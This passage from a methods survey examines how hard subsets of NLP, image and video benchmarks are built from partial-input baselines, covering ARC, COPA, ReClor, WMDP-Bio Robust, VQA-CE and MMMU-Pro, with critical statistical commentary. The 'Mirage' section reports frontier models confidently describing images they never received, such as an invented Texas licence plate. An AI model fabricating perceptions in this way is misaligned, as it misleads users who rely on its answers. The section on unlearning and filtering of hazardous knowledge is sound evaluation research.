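Three strong neural models of the time, Decomposable Attention, BiDAF and DGEM, did not do significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions were difficult, but also noted that nearly all the systems begin with a simple search for relevant sentences. These systems therefore share the weakness that defined the subset. The exception is TableILP, which works from tables of facts. The gap between its Easy Set and Challenge Set scores is much smaller, but mainly because it does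 poorly on the Easy Set.

The third row of the table shows how much the subset depends on the solver. The same retrieval method scored 1% with one corpus and 20% with another. Clark and colleagues informally checked a sample of Challenge questions and estimated that the second corpus mentions knowledge relevant to about 95% of them. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) likewise found that simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences although the corpus often contained enough text to support the answer. So in 2018 the Challenge Set consisted largely of questions for which retrieval failed to find useful text.

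All of these systems predate BERT, and their scores are only of historical interest, but the set is still in use. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists it as a "reasoning-intensive" benchmark. However, the sorting doesn't guarantee that a question requires reasoning, since both solvers would also fail a question that only requires knowing a little-known fact.

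*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a collection of open biomedical research questions, uses a similar rule. It labels a question "core" if GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 all fail it with full access to tools. In one part of the collection, 256 of the 525 questions are core. These capable models could fail a question for any reason, so the core questions provide little evidence about shortcuts.

### Questions cut to two words

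Sugawara and colleagues combined a partial-input baseline with a rule of thumb, and applied both to twelve reading-comprehension datasets. A question counts as hard if it meets two conditions:

1. A neural model that receives the passage and only the first two words of the question (and the options, if there are any) scores zero on it.
2. The correct answer does not appear in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question.

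The truncated question is a partial-input baseline, but the sentence rule isn't, because it uses the full question and the correct answer. The sentence rule does detect word overlap between the question and the passage, which a baseline without the question would miss.

The share of hard questions ranged from 12.5% in MS MARCO, which consists of search-engine queries, to 66.4% in the ARC Challenge set, for which Sugawara and colleagues used textbook passages. The table gives their results for six of the twelve datasets. Scores are accuracy for multiple-choice datasets and a measure of word overlap with the correct answer for the others. The easy scores can be calculated from the other columns.

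| Dataset | Hard share (%) | Whole set | Easy | Hard | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.7 | 77.2 | 83.2 | 45.2 | – |
| NarrativeQA | 28.2 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 39.6 | – |
| QAngaroo | 36.9 | 49.3 | 76.6 | 2.6 | – |
| MCScript | 27.1 | 75.5 | 92.9 | 28.7 | 50 |
| RACE | 58.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 25 |
| MCTest | 62.4 | 34.3 | 84.1 | 4.3 | 25 |

A score of 4.3% on a four-option test can't be a measure of difficulty, because guessing would score about 25%. The score is so low because the same type of model was used to select the hard items and then to answer them. On MCTest, this model scored 34.3% with the full question, 33.9% with two words and 34.9% with one. It evidently made almost no use of the rest of the question, so on the hard items it repeated the errors that had put them in the hard subset. The low score is good evidence that this model ignored most of the question, but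 another model might do fairly well on the same items.

To find out what the hard questions require, Sugawara and colleagues examined 30 questions from each subset of each dataset, 720 in all, without knowing which subset a question came from. In ten of the twelve datasets, hard questions more often required outside knowledge, and easy ones more often required only matching words. But some hard questions had no answer in the passage, including 30% of the hard questions sampled from ARC's Easy Set, compared with 3% of the easy ones. The researchers advised against adopting the hard subsets as new benchmarks, because the selection might introduce new biases.

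### Options alone: COPA and ReClor

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) tests causal common sense with a premise and two alternatives. For example, given that a man broke his toe, the model must decide whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on the alternatives without the premise. It averaged 59.6% over three runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

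In COPA, the cues include words as ordinary as "a" and "the". In 106 of the 500 training items, "a" occurs in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative is correct 57.5% of the time. When only one alternative contains "the", it is correct 38.8% of the time. Kavumba and colleagues counted a test item as easy if RoBERTa got it right without the premise in all three runs, which gave 190 easy items and 310 hard ones. With only two alternatives, three independent guesses will all be right on one item in eight, so luck affects this split more than it does ReClor's.

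They also changed the training data, which few builders of hard subsets do, and kept the test set the same to see whether the gap would go away. For every training item, they wrote a second premise that makes the other alternative correct. For example, if the man hid his feet, the hole in his sock is the better explanation. In the resulting Balanced COPA, each alternative is right once and wrong once, so its wording carries no information about the answer.

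| Training data | Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | BERT | 83.9 | 71.9 | 12.0 |
| COPA | RoBERTa | 91.6 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| Balanced COPA, half | BERT | 76.8 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| Balanced COPA, half | RoBERTa | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 |
| Balanced COPA | BERT | 74.7 | 74.4 | 0.3 |
| Balanced COPA | RoBERTa | 88.9 | 89.0 | −0.1 |

Half of Balanced COPA has as many items as the original training set, so the smaller gap in those rows doesn't come from extra data. The gap's disappearance is strong evidence that most of it came from cues the models had learned in training, because it should have remained if the hard items were simply more difficult. Results from older systems that never trained on COPA support this reading. These systems choose the alternative whose words are most strongly associated with the premise, and two of the three that Kavumba and colleagues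 compared had no significant gap.

Kavumba and colleagues concluded that BERT exploits the cues but that RoBERTa does not appear to. The second conclusion seems too generous, because RoBERTa's 6.3-point gap was statistically significant and balanced training removed it too.

Yu and colleagues used five choices-only baselines to split the ReClor test set into 440 easy and 560 hard items. The dataset's cues include option length and certain words. "Motive", for instance, occurs 23 times in the training options, and the option is correct in 65% of those cases, compared with an expected 25%. The table gives the accuracy of larger models that were not used to sort the items. The last two columns are for models first trained on RACE, a large set of English exam questions.

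| Model | Options only, easy | Options only, hard | Full input, easy | Full input, hard | With RACE, easy | With RACE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.3 | 21.3 | 72.0 | 32.3 | 73.9 | 39.3 |
| XLNet | 66.1 | 24.6 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| RoBERTa | 69.5 | 22.5 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 78.9 | 54.3 |

The passage and the question together raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 6 points on the easy subset and by 17.5 on the hard one. Training on RACE added another 3.4 points on the easy subset and 14.3 on the hard one. A reader who saw only the overall score could underestimate both improvements. The question alone did not help on the hard subset, where the three models scored between 20% and 25% when given the question and options without the passage.

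Yu and colleagues gave graduate students only 100 questions. The students scored 57.1% on easy items and 67.2% on hard ones, which is consistent with 24 right answers out of 42 and 39 out of 58. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that people find the hard items harder.

The model scores date from 2020, but ReClor is still in use. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for example, uses it to test general reasoning.

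### WMDP-Bio Robust

The splits described so far test whether a model has an ability. Safety researchers sometimes want to show instead that a model lacks certain knowledge. They usually test this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to dangerous capabilities but not itself dangerous. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions.

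O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to test whether removing text about hazardous biology from the training data would keep the knowledge out of a language model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms. They used the same filter for most of the "weak filter" model's training, but in the final phase they used a classifier to select some of the blocked documents and restore them.

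If filtering works, WMDP-Bio scores should drop towards 25%. But a model can score well above 25% without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives 46%, only about 7 points below the unfiltered model's 52.8% on the full benchmark.

To exclude the questions most open to guessing, WMDP-Bio Robust omits the 405 WMDP-Bio questions that three larger models all answered correctly from the options alone, and keeps the other 868. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) describes the usual prompt for this kind of test, which contains a few solved examples without their questions, followed by the options of a new item. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, about twice the chance rate. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months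 before WMDP was released, so the model is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers.

If the three models' successes had been independent, all three would have answered only about 179 of the same questions correctly. They all answered more than twice that many correctly, so they must rely on much the same features of the options.

The unanimity rule also keeps in the subset questions that only one or two of the models could answer from the choices alone. By calculation from the published figures, Llama 3.3 answered 291 (34%) of the remaining 868 questions correctly this way, Llama 4 Scout answered 249 (29%), and OLMo 2 answered 233 (27%). The subset is therefore much cleaner than the full benchmark but probably not free of cues. A choices-only classifier trained on WMDP might find more.

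| Model | All 1,273 (%) | 405 shortcut questions (%) | 868 robust questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

(The strong-filter row contains a small error somewhere, since its two parts average to 39.3% and not 39.9%.)

The split matters most for judging how much knowledge got past the filter. The weak-filter model scores 16 points above chance on all questions, which suggests a substantial leak, but only 9 points above chance on the robust questions. Even those 9 points may not reflect knowledge of biology, because the model's 34% is barely higher than what the three larger models score on the same questions from the answer choices alone. Testing this would require the weak-filter model's own choices-only score on the 868 robust questions.

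The split matters less for judging whether filtering helped. The weak filter removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the full benchmark and 51% on the robust questions, while the strong filter removed 46% and 47%. The strong filter looks slightly better on the full benchmark and slightly worse on the robust questions, but both differences are small enough to be noise.

The filtered models scored 17 and 24 points lower than the unfiltered one on the shortcut questions, against about 9 points on the robust ones. Removing biology texts should have made little difference if models answered the shortcut questions purely by test-taking tricks, such as choosing the longest option. Answering them apparently depends on biological knowledge too, perhaps because a model with some knowledge of biology can identify which option is a true statement. Choices-only success may therefore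 not always be a shortcut, and O'Brien and colleagues probably discarded some valid evidence along with the guessable items when they dropped all 405 questions.

A low score could also mean that a filtered model is bad at multiple-choice tests, since the filter may have removed examples of the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio Robust, and the difference between them stayed at just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the result.

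They also used a cloze version, which avoids choices-only cues altogether. The model receives the question with one answer at a time, and the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions; the rest are of the "all of the above" kind. The filtered models scored at about chance on those 1,076, which suggests that at least part of the 9 points on WMDP-Bio Robust came from comparing options. But the cloze version is also a harder test and could miss knowledge that a model can recognise but not produce.

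The choice of format also affects how one judges attacks that try to restore the knowledge. Attacks that manipulate a model's internal activations were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacked models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports something similar for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, in models from which researchers had tried to remove knowledge after training. The sample was very small, but the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other 7.

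Researchers who work on unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model, often try to make the model forget a collection of texts supplied with WMDP. *SHRED* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside that collection. A model that has forgotten every text in the collection can therefore keep a high score, even on robust questions, because a choices-only filter cannot correct for knowledge from other sources.

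Many researchers still measure forgetting by accuracy on the full set, as in *EvoMU* (2026) and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). *RepSelect* (2026) instead narrows WMDP-Bio to the 189 questions judged most suitable for unlearning and measures the probability of the correct answer, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds open-ended answers. Accuracy on the full set is likely to overstate how much knowledge remains after unlearning, for the same reason as with the filtered models. It may also overstate the size of the drop, since accuracy fell furthest on the shortcut questions in the *Deep Ignorance* results.

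### Cues within and beyond each baseline's reach

| Hard subset | What the baseline saw | Hard items | Cues it could find | Cues it could not find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Question and options | 2,590 of 7,787 | Sentences that state the answer, associated words | Length and style of options |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Passage, first two words of the question, any options | 12.5% to 66.4% of each dataset | A single candidate of the right type; word overlap, through the sentence rule | Overlap spread over several sentences |
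| COPA | Two alternatives | 310 of 500 | Words more common in correct alternatives | Associations between premise and alternative |
| ReClor | Four options | 560 of 1,000 | Length and wording of options | Overlap between passage and options |
| WMDP-Bio Robust | Four options | 868 of 1,273 | Length, detail and plausibility of options | Associations between question and option |

The ARC solvers and the choices-only baselines have nearly opposite limitations. The ARC solvers match options to questions but never trained on ARC's answers, so they could not learn cues such as a tendency for correct options to be longer or more specific. ARC does seem to contain such cues. Balepur and Rudinger name it as one of the two datasets with the highest choices-only accuracy in earlier tests, although they don't say whether this holds for the Challenge questions.

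COPA has the reverse problem. The three older systems that rely on word associations score between 60% and 69% on its hard subset, where guessing gives 50%. A baseline that never saw the premise could not have detected their success, or whether a model uses the direction of causation. In most COPA items only one alternative has any clear causal connection to the premise, so a model can often succeed without using the distinction between cause and effect questions. *Balanced COPA* does not fix this either.

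*Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) replaced the wrong alternative in each of COPA's 500 test items. If the item asks for a cause, the new wrong alternative is a plausible effect, and vice versa. Each pair of alternatives appears twice, once with each question, so a model that ignores whether the question asks for a cause or an effect can get only one of the two right.

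## Hard subsets of image and video benchmarks

A blind baseline is a partial-input baseline that receives only the text of an image or video question, including any answer options. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) report that a blind model correctly answers 44.1% of the validation questions in VQA v2, a large collection of photographs with free-form questions that people wrote about them. It can do this because some answers are much more common than others. For instance, when a training question contains the words "what", "color", "is" and "snow", the answer is "white" about nine times in ten.

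With video, researchers can also withhold the order of events. A single-frame baseline receives the question and one still from the video. The same reasoning applies as for a blind baseline. If one still is enough to answer a question, that question doesn't test whether a model can follow what happens over time.

### Counterexamples to mined rules

A blind baseline cannot detect a cue that lies partly in the image. In VQA v2, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph shows a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. To find such combinations, Dancette and colleagues ran an object detector on the training images and reduced each item to the words in the question, the objects in the image, and the answer, discarding word order and object positions. An algorithm then searched for sets of words and objects that appear together at least about eight times, and turned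 each set into a rule that predicts an answer. They kept the rules that were right at least 30% of the time on the training data, about 1.12 million in total. Roughly 90% of these use both words and objects.

A validation item is a counterexample if every rule that applies to it gives a wrong answer, and easy if at least one rule gives the right answer. The 63,298 counterexamples make up the VQA-CounterExamples subset (VQA-CE). Another 147,681 items are easy, and the remaining 3,375 match no rule and belong to neither group. The definition of "easy" is generous because several rules often apply to the same item and can disagree. When Dancette and colleagues merged the rules into one classifier by a weighted vote, it answered only 61.1% of the easy items correctly.

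The rules use both the question and the image, so they are a weak solver rather than a partial-input baseline. They resemble the two solvers behind the ARC Challenge set in this respect, but they come from their own benchmark's training answers and so reflect that benchmark's particular cues.

| Model | Whole set (%) | Easy (%) | Counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, merged | 42.3 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
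| Question only | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
| UpDown | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 77.7 | 32.9 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 |

The last three are full-input models from 2018 and 2019, and their easy-hard gaps are all above 40 points, about twice those of the first NLI models on SNLI. Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with shortcuts, because "yes" and "no" are the two most common answers in the whole set but are less frequent among the counterexamples, and a question with two possible answers is easier for any model than one with thousands.

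The models' answers give more direct evidence that they follow such rules. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation items and is wrong on four. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" on all 31, whereas the question-only model never did and mostly answered "baseball". Dancette and colleagues chose the rules that best matched the models' answers, so this example shows that the models follow some such rules but not how many.

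Results on the counterexamples also cast doubt on some debiasing methods. Researchers had developed most of these methods on VQA-CP, which *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) created by rearranging the VQA data. VQA-CP shifts answer frequencies between training and test, so that the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in one and "skiing" in the other. VQA-CE and the video subset below instead select items based on errors, in different ways. Six of the seven methods that Dancette and colleagues applied to UpDown raised its accuracy on VQA-CP by between 4 and 19 points, but none of the seven raised it by more than 0.5 points on the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suspect that the methods had benefited from knowledge of how VQA-CP shifts the answers.

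### One frame in place of a video

Single-frame baselines used to take a random frame or the middle one, which may be blurred or show nothing relevant. Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built a stronger one that they call the atemporal probe (ATP). It works in three steps:

1. Take a few frames from the video, shuffle them, and turn each into a vector with CLIP, a pretrained model that maps images and texts into the same vector space. CLIP itself receives no further training.
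2. Let a small trained network, which has no information about the order of the frames, pick one of these vectors with the help of the question.
3. Choose the answer whose text vector best matches the chosen frame.

The choice of frame makes a large difference. On How2QA, a set of questions about instructional videos, CLIP scored 50.1% with a single frame and ATP scored 65.1%, above the 60.9% of the best video model in the comparison. Counting questions often need only one frame, as long as it shows all the objects. With a weaker single-frame baseline, How2QA would have looked like a much better test of video understanding than it is.

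Buch and colleagues then tested ATP on NExT-QA, a set of five-option questions meant to measure causal and temporal understanding. ATP scored 49.2%, almost the same as the 49.7% of HGA, which uses motion as well as still frames. On the causal questions, ATP scored 2 points higher than HGA. To find the questions that do need the video, the researchers trained several copies of ATP and selected a subset, ATP-hard, based on the copies' confidence and agreement. They set the thresholds by cross-validation on the training set.

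| Model | All of NExT-QA (%) | ATP-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| ATP | 49.2 | 20.2 |
| Temp[ATP] | 51.5 | 38.8 |
| HGA | 49.7 | 44.1 |

ATP scores 20.2% on ATP-hard, which is what guessing would give, whereas it would score close to 0% on a subset of its own errors. ATP-hard therefore seems to consist mostly of questions on which one frame gives no useful information, rather than misleading information.

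The 24-point difference between HGA and ATP on the subset is partly due to Buch and colleagues using ATP to choose the questions. But they also have evidence that doesn't depend on any model's score. They labeled by hand which questions in part of the validation set require the video as a whole, and found that ATP-hard kept nearly all of these while dropping many of the others.

Temp[ATP] divides the video into segments, uses ATP to pick a frame from each, and combines the picks in order. It beats HGA by 1.8 points on the whole set but loses to it by 5.3 on ATP-hard. Buch and colleagues attribute the loss to HGA's motion features. Temp[ATP] may also lose because it is built on ATP and so has some of the weaknesses that defined the subset. Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they filtered text datasets with one pretrained model and then tested other models built on it.

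### Filters made of language models

Most benchmarks for today's multimodal models have no training set, so their builders usually filter questions by prompting language models without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, one of the first benchmarks made this way. Its builders took questions from existing benchmarks, excluded those that language models answered correctly without the image, and reviewed the rest by hand. The final set has 1,500 questions from six sources. Only 69 of these come from ScienceQA, and *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) notes that a text-only language model can solve over half of that benchmark.

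*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a stricter version of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, covering 30 subjects. It removes questions that text-only models could answer, adds more wrong options to the rest, and includes a version in which the question is part of the image. Models scored between 16.8 and 26.9 points lower than on MMMU. Only the first change is a blind filter. The other two would lower scores even if every MMMU question had needed its image, so the drop doesn't measure how many points on MMMU came from answering blind.

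*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues gave each question without its image eight times to each of five small or mid-sized models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini, GPT-5-Mini, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They removed a question if more than 50% of its 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the pool. The models answered 66.7% of AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, without the diagrams, and 51.2% of MMMU without the images.

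Luck hardly affects this rule, because independent guesses on a four-option question without any cue would practically never be right more than 20 times out of 40. But the rule keeps partly guessable questions. For example, if two of the five models always answer a question correctly without the image and the other three never do, 40% of the answers are right and the question stays.

Yuan and colleagues then filtered the questions in two more stages that didn't depend on blind answers. They removed 4,954 questions that 12 models nearly always answered correctly with the image, and then 1,569 that had wrong or ambiguous answers or that automatic scoring couldn't handle. The final MMGist has 7,262 questions and has been through much more filtering than a hard subset in the sense used so far.

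### What a blind model can learn from the test set

These three filters, like any prompted baseline, miss questions that become easy only after a model has learned the patterns of a particular benchmark. Brown and colleagues look for such questions with their Test-set Stress-Test, which compares the blind score of a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, before and after k-fold training on the test set.

They distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what a language model learned in pretraining. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without the video because refrigerators are about the same height everywhere. A statistical shortcut uses a regularity in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, the benchmark of indoor videos, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, a similar benchmark for images, some questions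 ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. A model couldn't know this from general knowledge, but it will soon learn it if it trains on some of the questions.

The scores below are mostly the average probability the model gives to the correct option. The VSI-Bench scores also cover numerical questions, which are scored by how close the answer is to the correct value.

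| Benchmark | Prompted, blind | Trained on other folds, blind | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench have similar prompted scores, but training raises the score more on VSI-Bench. The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both use questions generated from templates, which are likely to contain regularities that a model can learn in training.

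MMMU has the opposite problem. Training hardly helps, but GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model, as expected if they come from knowledge, while on VSI-Bench they stay flat. The contrast is a little less sharp than the table suggests, since training raises plain accuracy on MMMU by 5.4 points but not the average probability. Some of GPT-4o's success could also come from having seen the test questions in pretraining, rather than from general knowledge or patterns in the questions.

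Statistical shortcuts matter in practice because training data often comes from the same templates as the test. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Nearly all of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding could therefore have come from the text.

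### VSI-Bench-Debiased and its controls

To reduce these shortcuts, Brown and colleagues wrote a filter by hand for each type of question. One removes questions about an object's size when the answer is close to the average for that kind of object. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench, for instance, average 90 cm with a standard deviation of about 3 cm. Other filters remove questions whose answer is an option or pair of objects that is often correct. Together the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, leaving the 2,362 that form VSI-Bench-Debiased.

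After filtering, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B scored 32.0% blind, down from 44.7%. This drop was expected, because the filters target questions that are easy to answer blind. The score with the video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the vision-blind gap, the difference between the two scores, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

Having fewer questions could itself change the gap, so Brown and colleagues also removed 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial reasoning, the filters widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0 points, compared with 19.4 after random removal, so the choice of which questions to remove does matter. An automated version of the filter, which adapts AFLite to blind features and works within each question type, widened the fine-tuned model's gap less, to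 between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

The result depends heavily on the model, though. Cambrian-S and the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B had the highest blind scores before filtering. For the other five models, the change in the gap ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points, presumably because they had learned few of the shortcuts that the filters remove. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. This is one reason Brown and colleagues don't offer the new set as a replacement for VSI-Bench. They also didn't rerun the Stress-Test on the remaining questions, so new regularities may have appeared.

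As a negative control, they pruned MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little to learn. They ranked its 847 multiple-choice validation questions by how much training helped Qwen2-7B answer them and removed the top 100. The vision-blind gap of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well inside the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals, as expected if there are no statistical shortcuts to remove. But as Brown and colleagues point out, the control is weak, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap barely moved on VSI-Bench-Debiased either. The control would be more convincing with a model whose gap is known to change when shortcuts are removed.

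### Frontier models without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested how well much stronger models do without images. It defines a "mirage" as an answer that describes, without any sign of doubt, an image the model never received. When asked for the number on a license plate with no picture attached, Gemini-3-Pro gave a number and added that the plate was from Texas.

They ran four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This percentage includes the answers a model would get right by guessing. For example, one of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 80% with the scans would score about 50% by guessing at random without them, and so keep 62.5%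 of its accuracy.

The MMMU-Pro results are especially interesting because Yue and colleagues had already removed the questions that text-only models could answer. Asadi and colleagues used a version with 1,730 four-option questions and published how many of them three of the models answered correctly without the images. Guessing would score 25%, and the last column shows the share of each model's margin over 25% that remains without the images.

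| Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Accuracy kept (%) | Margin over chance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |

Asadi and colleagues stress that, in every case they tested, models scored more points without the images than they gained from seeing them. After subtracting chance, this is not true of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro on MMMU-Pro. Still, all three models correctly answer close to half of the questions without the image, about 20 points or more above chance. MMMU-Pro was meant to exclude such questions, but it was filtered with models from 2024, and a blind filter removes only the questions that its models can answer without the image.

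Stronger general knowledge is one likely reason. Leaked test questions are another, since both MMMU and MMMU-Pro are public. In a separate test on two medical and scientific benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about these specific datasets.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In their main tests, Asadi and colleagues removed the image but kept a prompt that told the model to answer from it. They then ran GPT-5.1 with an added instruction that said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower with the added instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5, and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues think a model told to guess becomes more cautious and stops using some of the patterns it otherwise uses.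 This is plausible, but they compared only one pair of prompts on one model, and the request for a reason may have had its own effect.

If the finding holds up, benchmark builders who state in the baseline's prompt that the image is unavailable, as Yang and colleagues did for CaptionQA, will underestimate how many questions can be answered without the image. Running the baseline with both prompts would be an easy precaution.

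Training a text-only model can identify still more questions that are answerable without the image. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with only 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, without giving it the images. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than the average radiologist. Filtering with prompted frontier models would have left many of these questions in the benchmark.

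Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers straight from the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models that were given the image. The classifiers could often tell answers that closely matched the model's image-free answer from answers to questions that the model had declined without the image, and did so best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few textual hints. The paper leaves a causal test to later work. If the hypothesis is right, removing guessable questions deals only with the first kind. Answers of the second kind would mostly be wrong on a hard subset and would lower the score, but readers couldn't tell from the score why it was lower.

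### When the evaluated models define the subset

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, is a hard subset in which the models under evaluation are their own blind baselines. Every model first answers the whole benchmark $B$ without images. If $B_i$ is the set of questions that model $i$ gets right, the cleaned benchmark is

$$B \setminus (B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_n).$$

A right answer from any model thus removes the question for all of them. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any training data, then also removes the questions that model gets right. Asadi and colleagues didn't use this step for their published results.

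Cleaning with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro left about a quarter of each benchmark. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical exam questions, and MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images. Both have five options per question. Each table cell gives accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini-2.5-Pro (%) | Gemini-3-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
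| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, only the second and third models swapped places, and Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. Asadi and colleagues take the swaps as a sign that blind answers had distorted the original rankings, but the differences between the two models are so small that they could easily be due to chance. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro leads GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1's new lead is about ten questions, and the lead it replaced was only 0.4 points.

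The differences between benchmarks are much larger. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, the models answer about 70% of the questions correctly with the images. None of them had answered any of these questions correctly without the images, so they evidently use the images there. On the cleaned MicroVQA, they score between 15% and 23%, where guessing would give 20%, so the images seem to have helped very little.

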